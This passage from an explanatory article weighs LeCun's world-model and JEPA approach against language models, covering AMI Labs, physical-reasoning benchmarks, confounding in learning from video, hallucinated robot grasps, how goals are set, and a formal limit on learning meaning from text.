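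Better prediction doesn't necessarily produce better plans. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports that the biggest improvement in predicting the next step brought the smallest improvement in planning. A planner has to predict many steps in a row, basing each prediction on the previous one, and it often considers actions that are rare in the training data. Both prediction and planning were much worse where data was sparse.

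### What AMI has shown so far

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, which is developing world models. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and in June had about a dozen staff and no product, Tech Times reported. In September Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even the partners and suppliers of such companies sometimes don't know what the companies are working on, and interprets the secrecy as a way to hold off competitors.

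The public evidence is therefore research, some of which predates the company. In a July 2026 talk, covered in Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, the co-founder Pascale Fung presented work that included Meta's V-JEPA 2, along with tests of physical reasoning. On IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model knows, for example, that solid objects can't pass through each other, generative models scored at most 55.6%. JEPA models did better, but still worse than people, who were almost perfect. On DeepPhy, people scored 64.7% and the best general model scored 41.2%. The models in that comparison included GPT-4o, from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the best language models of late 2026.

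### What watching leaves out

Watching someone act doesn't always show what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose a network learns from videos of people carrying cups, half of them full and half nearly empty. These are the chances of a spill:

| | One hand | Two hands |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup | 30% | 20% |
| Nearly empty cup | 4% | 2% |

Using two hands makes a spill less likely, however full the cup is. But people in the videos use two hands for 90% of the full cups and only 10% of the nearly empty ones, so two-handed carrying ends in a spill 18% of the time and one-handed carrying only 7%. If the cups are opaque and the videos don't show how full they are, the network will predict the videos correctly, but a robot that uses those predictions to avoid spills will carry cups with one hand. It would then spill 17% of its drinks, compared with 11% if it used two hands.

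If the network's input includes how full each cup is, it can learn the right answer from the same videos. When such a cause is hidden, a robot can still find the true difference between grips by choosing its grip at random, because the grip then no longer depends on how full the cup is.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) point out in *I Act Therefore I Am* that accurate prediction doesn't in general recover the causes of what happens. But they prove that a JEPA can recover d hidden variables if, among other conditions, it sees at least 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects. For three variables, that means at least seven such actions, so a thousand hours of the same movement would not be enough.

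A prediction model can also get good results on familiar cases without a usable model of its surroundings. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when the researchers required detours.

Robots' own recordings can mislead in the same way if they contain too few failures. In a test described in *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026), a real robot reached for a piece of fruit and missed, but a video model given the same movements showed the gripper lifting the fruit. On one set of recordings, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the arm but only 45.4 for the object. O'Shei attributes such errors to training data in which a closing gripper nearly always picks something up. V-JEPA 2's robot data included failures, which may help, though this test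 covered video generators rather than JEPAs.

LeCun accepts that a world model needs some experience of acting, which V-JEPA 2's second stage provides, but he argues that most of the learning can come from watching. In his keynote he noted that babies under three months can barely grasp anything or affect the world, so much of what they learn must come from observation. An older experiment supports the importance of acting. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens so that one walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. The passive kittens hadn't learned to connect what they saw with their own movements, and they failed tests of visually guided movement, such as avoiding an apparent drop, until they had spent some time moving freely.

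It is encouraging that a robot needed just 62 hours of action data. But that was for a few tabletop tasks with one type of arm, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many hours a household robot would need.

### Where the goals come from

A perfect world model could predict that a cup will break if it falls without having any goal of preventing that. Sutton raised a related objection to next-token prediction, and LeCun in effect accepts the point, since his design assigns goals to a separate cost module that prediction doesn't train.

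In the experiments so far, people have supplied the goals as photographs. This works for putting a cup on a plate, but a goal such as not waking a baby is hard to photograph. Photographs also contain irrelevant details. If the light has changed, the features may differ even when the cup is in the right place. Assran and colleagues suggest stating goals in language instead, which would give language models a role in LeCun's kind of system.

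For distant goals, LeCun's design relies on a critic, a value function that estimates future costs. The design therefore contains a form of reinforcement learning, and his disagreement with Silver and Sutton is mainly about how much a machine should learn before it starts pursuing goals.

### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun argues that language models can't truly reason or plan and "can't predict the consequences of their actions", as Tech Times reported. In his ECCV keynote, he said that a network reacts without thinking each time it produces a token. He acknowledged that models partly make up for this by writing out long chains of reasoning.

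Results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this argument. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of software into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. Work of this length requires a system to choose steps that serve a distant goal, notice when they fail and try something else. The whole system can therefore plan in these fields, whatever happens inside the network during a single token.

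LeCun can reply that mathematics and software are unusually convenient settings. An agent can run a program, read the error message and undo the change within seconds, so it needn't predict the result accurately, but a robot can't undo dropping a cup. In the keynote he granted that AI writes code and wins mathematics olympiads, then asked where the general household robots were, and the cars that can drive themselves anywhere. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, he said, while developers with billions of hours of driving data still can't match this by imitation.

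That challenge is fair, but it is narrower than the claim about reasoning and planning, and it also applies to his own approach. V-JEPA 2 grasped a box in a quarter of its attempts, and no JEPA has come close to running a household. The results do not show that text alone is enough, because reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to these systems. They do undermine his advice that the audience stop working on language models.

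### What the words leave out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on learning what a speaker means from text alone. More text or a larger network can't remove it. Suppose someone says "put it there" and points to one of eight shelves. If all eight are equally likely, the words leave 3 bits of uncertainty. Pointing supplies those bits, but a system that receives only the words has to guess.

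In general, if p is the probability of finding the intended meaning, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(meaning | words) − H(p)] ÷ log₂(number of meanings − 1)

H(meaning | words) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the words are known, and H(p) is the entropy of being right or wrong, calculated with the same formula as for a pass-or-fail reward. For the eight shelves, the limit is 1 − (3 − 0.54) ÷ 2.81, or one in eight.

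This supports LeCun's view that text omits things a person at the scene would know. But the theorem defines context as everything outside the current utterance, including the earlier conversation, so a longer text can supply some of what is missing, for example by mentioning that seven of the shelves are full. The theorem is about what speakers mean, and it sets no limit on how well a model can prove theorems or learn physics from books. Cheng and Cotterell note that the most capable language models no longer learn from text alone, since developers also train them on people's judgments of their answers.

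The mathematics behind the limit also applies to cameras. If an opaque cup looks the same from the outside whether it is full or empty, a robot cannot determine which it is from any amount of video of the outside and has to lift the cup to find out.
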